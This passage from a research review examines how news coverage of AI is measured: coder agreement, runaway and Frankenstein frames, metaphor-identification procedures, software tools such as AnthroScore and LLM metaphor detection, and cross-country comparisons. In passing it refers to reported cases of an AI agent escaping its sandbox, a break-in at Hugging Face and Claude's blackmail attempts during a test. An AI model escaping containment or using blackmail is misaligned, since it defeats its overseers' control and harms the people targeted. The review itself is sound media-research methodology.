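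It is still useful in a trial run, because the researchers can go back to the 20 disputed headlines and find out why the coders disagreed. If most of A's extra 12 contain the engineers' phrase "sandbox escape", a rule about technical terms might fix the problem. The researchers could also cautiously say that around 40 percent of the headlines use the metaphor, since A found 42 and B found 38. But the coders disagreed more than those similar totals suggest, since both found the metaphor in only 30 headlines and at least one found it in 50. The researchers couldn't claim that one newspaper uses the metaphor slightly more than another, especially if A had coded one paper and B the other.

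Raw agreement is more misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 headlines. Both find an imprisonment metaphor in 2 of them, only A finds one in 5, only B finds one in 3, and neither finds one in the other 90. They agree on 92 headlines, but kappa is only about 0.29, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. Monster and imprisonment metaphors may well be rare in a broad sample of AI news, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that the coders can recognize them.

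Agreement figures from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers use different formulas. Krippendorff's alpha for the 100 escape headlines would be 0.59, close to kappa. Chuan and colleagues used an index by Perreault and Leigh that corrects only for the number of categories, which would give 0.77 for the same headlines. They reported an average of 0.8, so their coders may have agreed much less about a rare item such as "run-away-train" than about whether an article concerned business.

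### The runaway frame, from nuclear power to AI

Researchers studied stories about runaway technology long before they coded AI news. In a 1989 study, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani sorted media coverage of nuclear power into "packages" of arguments and images that belong together. In their "progress" package, nuclear power was a test of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth.

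That package dominated early on. In Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet recalls slogans of the 1950s and 1960s such as "atoms for peace" and "electricity too cheap to meter". Coverage began to change in the 1970s, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania completed the shift. Journalists then turned to frames of runaway technology and public accountability (whether the people in charge answer to the public). Nisbet dates the start of a partial reversal to 2001, under President George W. Bush.

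Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, credits Gamson and Modigliani with identifying a set of frames that recur in debates about science. Later researchers used these frames to study food and medical biotechnology and the dispute over evolution, and Nisbet applied them to climate change. The version in Nisbet and Scheufele's *A typology of frames specific to science related issues* gives one frame three names: Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and runaway science. This frame covers both calls for precaution against a possible catastrophe and the fatalistic view that the path is chosen and there is "no turning back".

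These two attitudes lead to opposite remedies. A columnist who wants AI companies to stop before it is too late and one who thinks it is already too late would both get this code. So might an executive who argues that nobody can stop AI and that his company should therefore build it first. Nisbet warns against confusing a frame with a policy position, because people can use any frame to argue for or against a policy, or to take no position. He says the publicity for Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which included a poster of a hurricane rising from a smokestack, presented an environmental Frankenstein's monster. Gore wanted to prompt action, but Nisbet argues that such appeals can leave people fatalistic if nobody tells them what they can do.

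The fatalistic version can appear without a monster, and a coder looking only for monsters would then miss it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that journalists repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this serves the interests of large technology companies.

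### "Frankenstein monster" as a category

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, applied these ideas to articles about AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. After removing duplicates and very short items, they had 10,089 articles and read roughly every tenth one, 1,039 in all.

Chuan and colleagues had started with categories from earlier research, but Cools and colleagues built theirs from the articles. They marked 1,937 passages, noting causes, consequences, solutions, moral judgments and metaphors, and grouped these notes into ten frames, which they arranged from utopian to dystopian. "Gate to heaven", the most utopian, describes machines freeing people from having to work. "Helping hand" presents AI as a useful tool, and the other two positive frames are about economic and social progress and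 about human responsibility for technology. "Uncertainty" and "Ethics" are neutral. The four negative frames are "Conflict", "Shortcoming", "Kasparov syndrome" and the most dystopian, "Frankenstein monster". Only 76 articles had no frame, and most of these were routine company news.

"Kasparov syndrome" refers to Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to an IBM computer in 1997. In this frame people may lose control to machines, while in "Frankenstein monster" they have already lost it. The boundary is unclear because the researchers illustrate both frames with machines taking people's jobs. They also found that "Frankenstein monster" was prominent in articles about work. They could therefore apply this label to a sober business story about automation that mentions no creature or reckless inventor. The category is closer to the runaway frame than to the monster metaphor, and it doesn't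 measure how often reporters described AI as a monster.

The word "dystopian" is also misleading because it includes the "shortcoming" frame. One example of that frame is a 1989 Washington Post article about translation machines that could translate words but not meaning. Reporting that a machine doesn't work is negative, but it isn't a warning that the machine will take over.

Cools and colleagues concluded that the coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic overall, with a darker period up to the end of the 1990s and a brighter one afterward. Chuan and colleagues also found more benefits than risks, which makes the overall finding believable. The details are less certain because Cools and colleagues don't report how well their coders agreed, and they contradict themselves about "Shortcoming". They list it among the three most prominent frames, along with "Helping hand" and "Conflict",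 but elsewhere rank it below "Gate to heaven", which isn't one of those three. The sample averages only 29 articles a year, and far more of the coverage came after 2015 than before, so the claim about the 1980s and 1990s must rest on few articles.

### Finding metaphors word by word

To count the metaphors themselves, a researcher needs a rule for recognizing them. Linguists often use the Metaphor Identification Procedure, which the Pragglejaz Group published in 2007. The analyst reads the whole text to understand what it is about, then divides it into words or fixed phrases. For each one, the analyst works out its meaning in context and checks, usually in a dictionary, whether it has a more basic current meaning. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete or more closely connected to the body. If the two meanings differ, but a reader can understand the meaning in context by comparing it with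 the basic one, the analyst marks the word or phrase as metaphorical.

The sentence "The agent escaped its sandbox" is a good test. "The" and "its" do grammatical work and can be set aside.

| Word | Meaning in this sentence | More basic meaning | Metaphorical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent | a program that carries out tasks with little direction | a person who acts for someone else | yes |
| escaped | sent commands past the limits of a test | got away from a place of confinement | yes |
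| sandbox | a restricted computing environment | a box of sand where children play | yes |

Three of the five words in "The agent escaped its sandbox" are metaphorical, but only "escaped" suggests a fugitive. "Sandbox", if anything, suggests children playing. If a reporter changes "escaped" to "left", the score stays the same, because "left" also has a more basic, physical meaning, but the sentence no longer suggests a fugitive. Coders can use the procedure to establish that a word is metaphorical, but they still have to judge what the metaphor implies.

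"Sandbox" and "jailbreak" are hard to classify because they are also ordinary technical terms. Phone owners used "jailbreak" for removing a manufacturer's restrictions, and it now also means getting a chatbot to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. People still know what literal sandboxes and jailbreaks are, so both words pass the test for metaphor. But a reporter who writes "jailbreak" may only be using the standard name, and the alternatives are long and awkward.

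If coders treat every "jailbreak" as an imprisonment metaphor, an increase in computer security stories will be miscounted as an increase in concern for chatbots as captives. If they exclude all technical terms, they will miss writers who revive the prison image with talk of guards, cells and a longing to get out. One workable solution is to give technical uses their own code and count an imprisonment metaphor only when the writer develops the image. Even then, coders can't tell from a dictionary whether a reader pictures a jail. A security engineer may no longer notice the jail in "jailbreak", while a newspaper reader meeting the term for the first time may picture one.

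*Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (Esbrí-Blasco, 2024) combines an adapted version of the procedure with semantic frames, a concept from linguistics that differs from Entman's frames. A semantic frame is a person's knowledge of a typical situation and the roles in it, such as a master giving a slave an order. When a writer calls AI a slave, the user becomes the master and the user's instruction becomes the order. The image resembles the imprisonment metaphor, since a slave is not free, but it doesn't necessarily invite sympathy. Esbrí-Blasco quotes one blogger who worries about AI slaves "developing their own will".

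Other bloggers compared AI to a copilot, or to a guide dog, which may have sharper senses than its owner but doesn't choose the destination. Some described developing AI as tending a garden, or using AI as taking steroids, which improve performance now but do harm later. Esbrí-Blasco also identifies a metaphor of alien invasion. One example calls AIs "aliens", but another says only that AI is "invading all areas of our lives". "Invading" is clearly a metaphor here, but identifying the invader takes interpretation. Armies and weeds also invade, so the second example is weak evidence for aliens.

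Esbrí-Blasco studied blog posts rather than news and chose metaphors for their richness, leaving out plainer ones, such as AI as a tool, as too general. The study is therefore useful for understanding how particular comparisons work, but it can't show how common they are.

### How much AI news is alarm?

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI news is not mostly alarm. It examfines 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Each article had to discuss AI in its title or first paragraph, a stricter test than Chuan and colleagues' keyword search. Three trained graduate students coded the articles, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was generally above 0.80.

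Benefits dominated 46 percent of the articles and costs dominated 37 percent. This result depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample and was by far the most positive of the three papers. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated 46 percent of articles and benefits 34 percent.

The most common complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI had shortcomings. Only 9 percent, or about 19 articles, mentioned an unforeseen risk or a "run-away train". Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues also found more disappointment with AI than grand promises about it, although most articles contained neither.

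The sources reporters quoted may help explain the tone. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent emphasized benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited no such person. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the reporters' minds, since a reporter already writing a favorable story about a product has good reason to call the people who made it.

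The sample ends in the month of the LaMDA story. In one of the sample's most alarming passages, from a Washington Post column about Google's AI, Christine Emba wrote that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues treat such statements as a very minor part of the coverage.

However, the sample also ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues think existential warnings became more prominent afterward, and studies that extend into 2023 and 2024 give this some support. According to the University of Manchester, Magalhães and Smit reject the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI, but they found that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate impacts were common in all three newspapers. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, used software to group about 1,660 articles in English and Spanish by topic,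 then read representative examples. One of their six narratives, "AI versus human", includes extinction and loss of control. Its frequency can't be used to measure alarm, because it also includes articles about whether a computer could devise a theory of everything and an opinion piece arguing that AI isn't intelligent.

AI pictures in six German newspapers and magazines showed people more often than robots. Critics often complain that the media illustrate AI with humanoid robots, and a web search for "AI images" does find plenty. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues coded 818 images from the German publications, covering 2019 and the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The coders recorded each person, robot, computer or other object. People made up 44 percent of these objects in the first period and 45 percent in the second, while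 robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent. Most of the people were the subjects of the articles, often scientists, managers or artists.

Robots' share of the images fell, but their number rose from about 35 to 67 because the papers printed more than four times as many AI images in the second period. Almost all of the later robots looked human, so a regular reader could have seen more humanoid robots than before and reasonably felt that they were everywhere. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also cite an automated study of articles collected by the website AI Topics. It found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common from 2015 to 2019. The German result may not apply elsewhere, or to tabloids, which the researchers left out because they had found few illustrated AI articles in them.

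The German coders agreed well about what the pictures showed, with alpha values between 0.74 and 1. Their judgments about frames are less certain. The researchers measured these with Holsti's coefficient, the share of decisions on which coders agree, and it was only 0.64 for whether an article and its picture presented AI as an opportunity. If "yes" and "no" had been equally common, correcting for chance would reduce this to 0.28. The researchers argue that they analyzed the frame codes only in combination, and that agreement on them averaged 0.86. Even so, the finding that people outnumber robots is much more reliable than the finding that opportunity was the most common frame.

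Coders would record a photograph of a worried scientist as a picture of a person, even if it appeared under a headline about human extinction. A count of frames also can't show whether the alarm was justified. A coder following a fixed rule would code the false alarm about Facebook's bots the same way as the real break-in at Hugging Face.

None of these studies reports how often journalists used escape or imprisonment metaphors. The nearest figure is the 9 percent for unforeseen or runaway risks, which comes from three newspapers in a single year and includes articles with no such metaphor. Counting the metaphors in today's news would take a lot of reading, and Vicsek and colleagues observe that the volume of coverage since ChatGPT has led most researchers to study only headlines or parts of articles. This can change the result. A coder who read only the headlines about Claude's blackmail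 attempts, for example, would usually have missed that they happened in a test.

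## Measuring news language with software

Software can process thousands of complete articles, so researchers who use it don't have to limit themselves to headlines. But most of the tools they have used on AI news measure features such as topics, warnings or human pronouns, not metaphors. More recently, several teams have tested whether large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can find metaphors. These models are accurate enough to help count metaphors, but their accuracy varies so much between texts and prompts that people still have to check a sample by hand.

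### Word lists and topic models

The simplest method is to search for words on a list. A researcher looking for escape metaphors might count articles that contain both "AI" and "escape". This would include an invented headline such as *AI app helps hikers escape wildfire*, where "escape" is literal, and miss *Chatbot slips its leash*, which describes AI as a runaway animal. Adding "leash" to the list would catch the second headline, but also any articles about AI products for dogs that use the word literally.

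Topic models and similar methods sort articles into groups that share many words. In a 2022 study, Nguyen and Hekman did this with 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Their software gave a word more weight if it was common in one article but rare in the rest, then sorted the articles into 14 groups. They chose a name for each group by looking at its top ten words. When they coded 210 articles by hand, their results matched the software's about 90 percent of the time.

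The sorting therefore worked, but it grouped articles by topic, under names like "A.I. Weapons" and "A.I. & Healthcare". An article that treats a military drone as a tool and one that treats it as a monster would probably both be grouped under weapons, because most of their other words would be the same. Nguyen and Hekman also used a list of phrases to search for four kinds of risk, which were surveillance, biased data, cybercrime and disinformation, but the list didn't cover loss of control. They acknowledged that their method was not suited to studying recurring metaphors. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, similarly object that the study doesn't go beyond word frequencies.

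Software can also analyze grammar. "AI is crafting content" presents AI as the actor, while "AI is being used to craft content" presents it as a tool. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) treats this difference as separate from the choice of verb, since "producing" sounds less human than "crafting" in either sentence.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers. Their software used grammar to pick out headlines in which AI performed the action, and the researchers sorted the verbs into human and non-human ones. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each headline represented AI as something that "can uprise and escape human control". They combined these results with other features into an index of "AI anxiety", which rose by about 11 percent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT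 in November 2022.

The index is hard to interpret because its other components include pronouns, the future tense and how easy a headline is to read. An invented headline like *Which chatbot will you use next year?* could score fairly high without suggesting any danger. The question about escape is closer to the subject, but the correct answer would also be yes for *Experts fear losing control of AI*, which doesn't describe an escape. Sanguinetti and Palomo leave metaphors for future research.

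### Labeling events and roles

Ryazanov and colleagues used semantic frames, which are typical situations with roles. Esbrí-Blasco also used them to study metaphors. The FrameNet database describes hundreds of frames. In its "Warning" frame, for example, a speaker warns someone about a topic. Ryazanov and colleagues ran a program called LOME, which finds the word that evokes a frame and then identifies the words that fill its roles. The first sentence in this table is their example, and the other two are invented.

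| Sentence | Word that signals a warning | Speaker | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images? | warning | artists | against using AI-generated images |
| Scientists warn about AI | warn | scientists | about AI |
| AI warns about scientists | warns | AI | about scientists |

A word list would treat the last two sentences as the same, but the program would put AI in a different role in each.

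Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. They used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, whereas the hand-coded studies rely heavily on the New York Times and other papers that charge for access. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 5,846 articles with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

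To measure alarm, the researchers chose 19 frames related to danger, such as "Warning", "Catastrophe", "Theft" and "Killing". The share of articles with at least one of these frames in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent afterward. Part of this increase may have occurred because articles mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include a danger frame. A better measure is the danger frames' share of all the frames the program found, which doesn't depend on how often an article mentions AI. It rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent.

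The "Warning" frame's share tripled, growing more than any other danger frame's. There were more warnings to report, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that journalists had become more alarmist. In March 2023, for example, prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The software would count an accurate report of the letter as a warning.

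A danger frame also doesn't mean that AI is the danger, since an article may be about software that detects fraud or disease. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. The increase is much too large to be explained by differences between the two researchers, who agreed on about 80 percent of the individual sentences.

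Most of these sentences were not about human extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the increase first to specific dangers such as fraud, and second to vague ones. In their table, though, the largest category in the second period is unspecified or broad risk, which roughly doubled for both coders. There were also more sentences about danger to humanity, but their share of the sentences that blamed AI fell from about a third to about a quarter.

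The same study measured human-like wording by counting sentences in which AI was the thinker or speaker. These fell from 3.22 percent of sentences before the launch to 2.33 percent after it. Alarm and human-like wording therefore did not rise together, which is a problem for anyone who uses one to measure the other. A journalist can report on AI fraud without describing the software as thinking, and a story that does describe AI that way can be cheerful.

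Silly stories explain about two-thirds of the decline. In the summer of 2022, news sites published many articles about AI-generated pictures of celebrities, with lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70." The two coders put 42 and 48 of the 190 earlier sentences in this category, but only 11 and 17 of a sample of 200 later ones. Without the silly stories, the figures would be roughly 2.5 percent before the launch and 2.2 percent after it.

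The method also counted only sentences in which the word "AI" filled the role. It would include "AI said" but not "ChatGPT said", which reporters had much more reason to write once ChatGPT existed. When Ryazanov and colleagues looked at ChatGPT separately, most of its common roles involved communication, such as answering or receiving a request. Some of the human-like wording may therefore have moved from "AI" to "ChatGPT", which this measure did not count.

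The share of such sentences declined, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011, so someone reading the news in general would have come across many more of them.

A researcher could use frame semantics to find escape metaphors by searching for sentences in which AI is the one escaping, but none of the 19 danger frames covers escape. Even with a suitable frame, someone would have to separate metaphors from literal uses, because the program labels the situation a word describes whether or not the writer means it literally.

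### AnthroScore

*ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a text describes a technology as human, without using a list of words or roles. The method hides the technology's name in a sentence and uses a language model to calculate which pronouns would fit the gap. The model, RoBERTa, was trained on a huge amount of text to fill in missing words. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the sentence probably describes the technology as if it were a person.

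AnthroScore adds up the model's probabilities for "he", "she", "him" and "her", and does the same for "it" and "its". The score for the sentence, A, is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

A = ln (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones, and a score of −1 means the reverse. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the remaining probability would go to other words.

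| Sentence with the AI term hidden | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Ratio | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ___ escaped from the laboratory overnight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.10 |
| ___ made an unapproved network connection | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores. If an article consisted of these two sentences, its score would be −0.95, which would hide that one of them reads like a story about a fugitive. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) avoids this by counting the texts that have at least one sentence above zero. By that measure, the share of research abstracts with human-like wording rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024.

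To check the score, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing their scores and judged whether each implied feelings, thoughts or human-like action. The sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to score above average. Sentences about people also scored much higher than sentences about technology. This is decent evidence that the score measures what it is supposed to, although the two readers were experts who had worked out their disagreements about most of the sentences together. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the general public might judge the sentences differently.

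The researchers then compared scientific papers with 13,719 news headlines, including opening lines, about those papers, looking at sentences about technical objects such as algorithms, models and systems. The headlines scored higher than the papers' abstracts, even when the researchers included only papers that the news articles had cited. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool".

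Journalists therefore seem to add human-like wording to the research they report, but part of the gap may come from the difference between headlines and abstracts. Scientists often write sentences like "we propose a model", in which the model is the object, and "propose" was among the most typical verbs of low-scoring abstracts. Headline writers have little need for such sentences and are more likely to make the model the subject and say that it beat someone.

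Headlines could score well above abstracts and still fall below zero, where non-human pronouns are more likely than human ones, so a higher score doesn't mean that most headlines treated software as a person. The average in the researchers' random sample of sentences was −3.28, meaning non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones. Headline scores didn't increase significantly over the years, while abstract scores did.

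AnthroScore is less suitable for the metaphors in AI risk news. It should work for some prisoner metaphors, because people who long for freedom are usually called "he" or "she". But people often call a monster or an escaped tiger "it", so a frightening sentence about a creature on the loose might get a low score. The score also doesn't reflect whether a writer accepts the human comparison. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples begins, "Large language models don't actually think". A word list has the same problem with Eoin Higgins's headline, which denies that there are any rogue agents.

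### Finding metaphors with large language models

A researcher can give a large language model a definition of metaphor and ask it to mark the metaphorical words in an article. Researchers usually grade the result with an F1 score, which is a kind of average of precision, the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall, the share of the metaphorical words that it found. Suppose an article has 100 metaphorical words, and the model marks 120 words, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 out of 120, or 0.67, its recall is 80 out of 100, or 0.80, and its F1 score is 0.73.

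Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor identification using large language models*, reported about this level of accuracy for OpenAI's o3 model with a basic prompt. They tested ten models on 94 complete film reviews in which people had already marked the metaphors. Giving o3 examples with explanations raised its median F1 score to 0.76. The best result, 0.79, came from a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, after further training on most of the reviews. Letting the models consult the human coders' codebook helped least.

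For a study of AI news, a model's mistakes matter more than its average scores. Fuoli and colleagues found that their best model often missed very familiar metaphors and personification. It completely missed the phrase "the fury mother nature can unleash", for example. A model with this weakness might also miss descriptions of a company that "unleashes" its creation or a chatbot that longs to be free.

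Other tests show how much accuracy depends on the texts. Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, tested Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 on several standard collections of sentences. Their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.82 on a collection that tests only verbs. On a more varied collection, in which only 22 percent of the test words were metaphorical, the scores fell to 0.34 and 0.33 because the models marked too many literal words as metaphors. A smaller model trained for the task scored 0.78. Otmakhova and colleagues consider the second collection closer to practical use. Escape metaphors are probably much rarer in AI news than metaphors in general were in that collection.

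The researchers' own model, which also identifies semantic frames, scored 0.97 on climate news. They checked only a sample of sentences in which the model had already found metaphors, so the score reflects how many of its finds were wrong but not how many metaphors it missed.

In *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between old and new texts. Their model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.82 on an existing collection that it might have seen during training. To rule out memorization, an expert labeled 100 examples from tweets about immigration that nobody had labeled for metaphor in this way before, and the score fell to 0.64. Leto and colleagues considered this good enough for their purpose of grouping large numbers of metaphors.

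The wording of the prompt can also change the result, and a more detailed prompt can make it worse. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, searched 400,000 tweets for metaphors that dehumanize immigrants, such as floods and vermin. They had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets, then used those judgments to compare a short prompt with a longer one that defined metaphor and described each category. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the longer prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.66 to 0.51.

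Those scores count a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30 percent of the annotators thought it was. The longer prompt raised GPT-4o's scores when most annotators had to agree, but lowered them when 10 percent were enough. So even for one model, the best prompt depended on how obvious a metaphor had to be before it counted.

Finding a metaphor is only the first step, because similar metaphors can imply different things. Otmakhova and colleagues point out that "flood" and "wave" both compare immigrants to water, but a flood fills a place and has to be stopped, while a wave may just be a large amount. Similarly, saying that a chatbot "tunnels out" or that its maker "grants it parole" compares it to a prisoner, but only the first phrase describes an escape.

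The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. They would still need to be tested on AI news, because a model's score on film reviews or tweets doesn't show how well it will do there.

### How to count escape metaphors

A study could use these methods to find out whether escape metaphors became more common in AI news after the Hugging Face break-in. It would collect articles published in 2025 and 2026 by the same outlets, including tabloids and free sites. The search should use "AI", "chatbot", "agent" and the names of major models and companies, but not "escape" or "rogue", because selecting articles by the metaphor would make it look more common than it is. The researchers should keep the full text and record headlines separately. They also need to decide how to count copies of the same wire story. Counting every copy measures what readers might see,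 while counting the story once measures how often journalists chose the metaphor.

Next, they would write labels that separate the cases a word list confuses. All the examples here are invented.

| Label | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Developed escape metaphor | The bot has been on the run since Friday | yes |
| Escape verb alone | The agent escaped its test environment | yes, with a separate total |
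| Technical term | Engineers fixed a sandbox escape | separately |
| Rejected metaphor | The program did not "break out" of anything | separately |
| Someone else escapes | The company escaped a fine over its chatbot | no |

The coders should also record whether each metaphor came from the reporter, the headline writer or a person quoted in the article. This would help with cases like the word "rogue" in the Hugging Face coverage.

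The prompt can follow the Metaphor Identification Procedure, like the one in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). That prompt has a separate category for possible personification, which might reduce the error that Fuoli and colleagues found. The researchers would add the labels above, with examples, and try several prompts on at least two models. They should use a few hundred hand-coded articles to choose a prompt and different ones for the final test, because results on the articles used to choose the prompt could overstate its accuracy.

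For the final test, two coders would label new articles without seeing the software's answers. For each year, the articles should include some that the software flagged and some that it didn't. The years should be tested separately because the language may have changed. After July 2026, for example, reporters may have used the technical term "sandbox escape" much more often, and the software might mistake it for a developed metaphor.

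The following numbers are invented. They are counts of articles with at least one developed escape metaphor, in an example where the coders checked 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged articles from each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles collected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Articles the software flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Share of flagged articles that coders confirmed | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated correct flags | 240 | 240 |
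| Share of unflagged articles with a metaphor | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Estimated missed articles | 155 | 160 |
| Estimated total | 395 | 400 |

The software's count doubled from 2025 to 2026, but the estimated number of articles with the metaphor hardly changed. All the apparent growth came from false alarms. The software also missed about 40 percent of the real cases in both years. Its original count was too low for 2025 and too high for 2026, when false alarms outnumbered missed cases.

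These estimates are rough. The coders found only 16 metaphors in the 1,000 unflagged articles from 2025 (1.6 percent), and chance could easily have made that number higher or lower. The true number of missed articles could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 250. To narrow the range, the coders could read more unflagged articles, or draw extra ones from those that contain words like "loose", "leash" and "break out" and adjust the estimate for the oversampling.

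## Comparing countries and news outlets

Large North American newspapers portray AI more negatively than their counterparts in China, India and the Middle East. They also seem more negative about other subjects, so a researcher who compared only AI stories might wrongly conclude that American journalists are unusually afraid of AI. Several teams have compared tone, topics and lessons across thousands of articles from many countries, but the studies of metaphors outside English are much smaller.

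### Dates, outlets and baselines

A fair comparison between countries needs articles from the same period and from similar outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues found that danger language became more common after ChatGPT's launch, so a study that compared Indian articles from 2022 with American ones from 2023 would partly measure the effect of the date. Vicsek and colleagues found that three elite US dailies tended to be cautious about AI rather than hyping it. A researcher who compared those papers with Indian tabloids might mistake a difference between kinds of newspaper for a difference between countries.

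Even within one study, a changing mix of outlets can distort the result. After ChatGPT's launch, the index of AI anxiety in *An Alien in the Newsroom* fell by 7 percent in the five national papers but rose by 61 percent in the five regional ones. The study gives separate figures for four of the regional papers, and their increases were all smaller than that, ranging from 16 to 59 percent.

The likely reason is that each newspaper's share of the headlines changed. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish paper with the lowest anxiety score of the ten, published 79 AI headlines in the six months before the launch. The Manchester Evening News, which had the highest score, published very few. Afterward, La Voz de Galicia published twice as many AI headlines as before, and the Manchester Evening News published 27 times as many. This shift would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed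 how it wrote about AI.

Researchers also need a baseline for how each outlet covers other subjects. If 40 percent of one paper's AI stories are negative and 20 percent of another's are, the first paper looks more hostile to AI. But if half of the first paper's other stories are negative too, its AI coverage is less negative than its other coverage. Another technology can also serve as a baseline. Graves-Sandriman compared news about generative AI with news about big data and found that journalists presented both as revolutionary and important, but only generative AI as human-like. Without the comparison, the "revolutionary" description might have looked specific to AI.

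### The moral of the story

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between January 2022 and September 9, 2024. They got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They had GPT-4o list each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. From the rejected articles, they drew 1,000 per region as a comparison group. The paper's abstract describes all 12,924 articles as being about AI, although that total includes the comparison group.

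The North American outlets were the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and Canada's Globe and Mail. They were compared with three Indian newspapers, three Middle Eastern outlets, the South China Morning Post and China Daily. All are large, but they work under different conditions. China Daily is state-run, and a study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, found almost no discussion of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. A journalist there who worries about AI may not be free to say so in print.

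To compare the articles, Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each story in one sentence, then summarize it in up to three keywords. For an invented article about a hospital whose new software missed tumors, the moral might be "Test new tools before relying on them", and the keywords might be "prudence" and "responsibility". They counted 13 keywords as cautionary, including "risk", "safety", "privacy", "security" and "trust". Some of these are doubtful signs of caution, because a cheerful story about a bank that uses AI to stop fraud could easily get "security" and "trust".

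The keywords that most distinguished North American stories included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Stories from the other regions more often had morals about progress, prosperity or cooperation. Because greed and exploitation are faults of people and companies, much of the caution in North American stories may have little to do with machines that turn on their makers.

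The two models often produced different keywords. Piper and Pearman compared the models' ranked lists with a measure that gives 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no keywords in common. The score was 0.32 for the top 10 keywords and 0.40 for the top 100, which they call low to moderate agreement. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since one model could give "prudence" where the other gives "caution", and both count as cautionary.

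But the models also differed on how often a story had a cautionary moral at all. The odds of one were about half as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini, a difference roughly as large as the one between Chinese and North American outlets. This doesn't create the gap between regions, because both models read every article, and Piper and Pearman found the regional gap with each model separately. But the share of cautionary stories depends on the model used, so it can't be treated as a fact about the news.

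In a check on 100 articles, people rated 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. These ratings are reassuring, but the test is not strict, because a person can accept a keyword without having drawn that lesson from the article.

### Adjusting for tone

The models also labeled each article as positive, neutral or negative, and the table gives the predicted share of negative articles. Piper and Pearman state the North American figures and the range for the other regions, and the coefficients in their appendix show where each region falls in that range.

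| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Middle East | 14.7% | about 22% |
| India | about 14% | 14.9% |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% |

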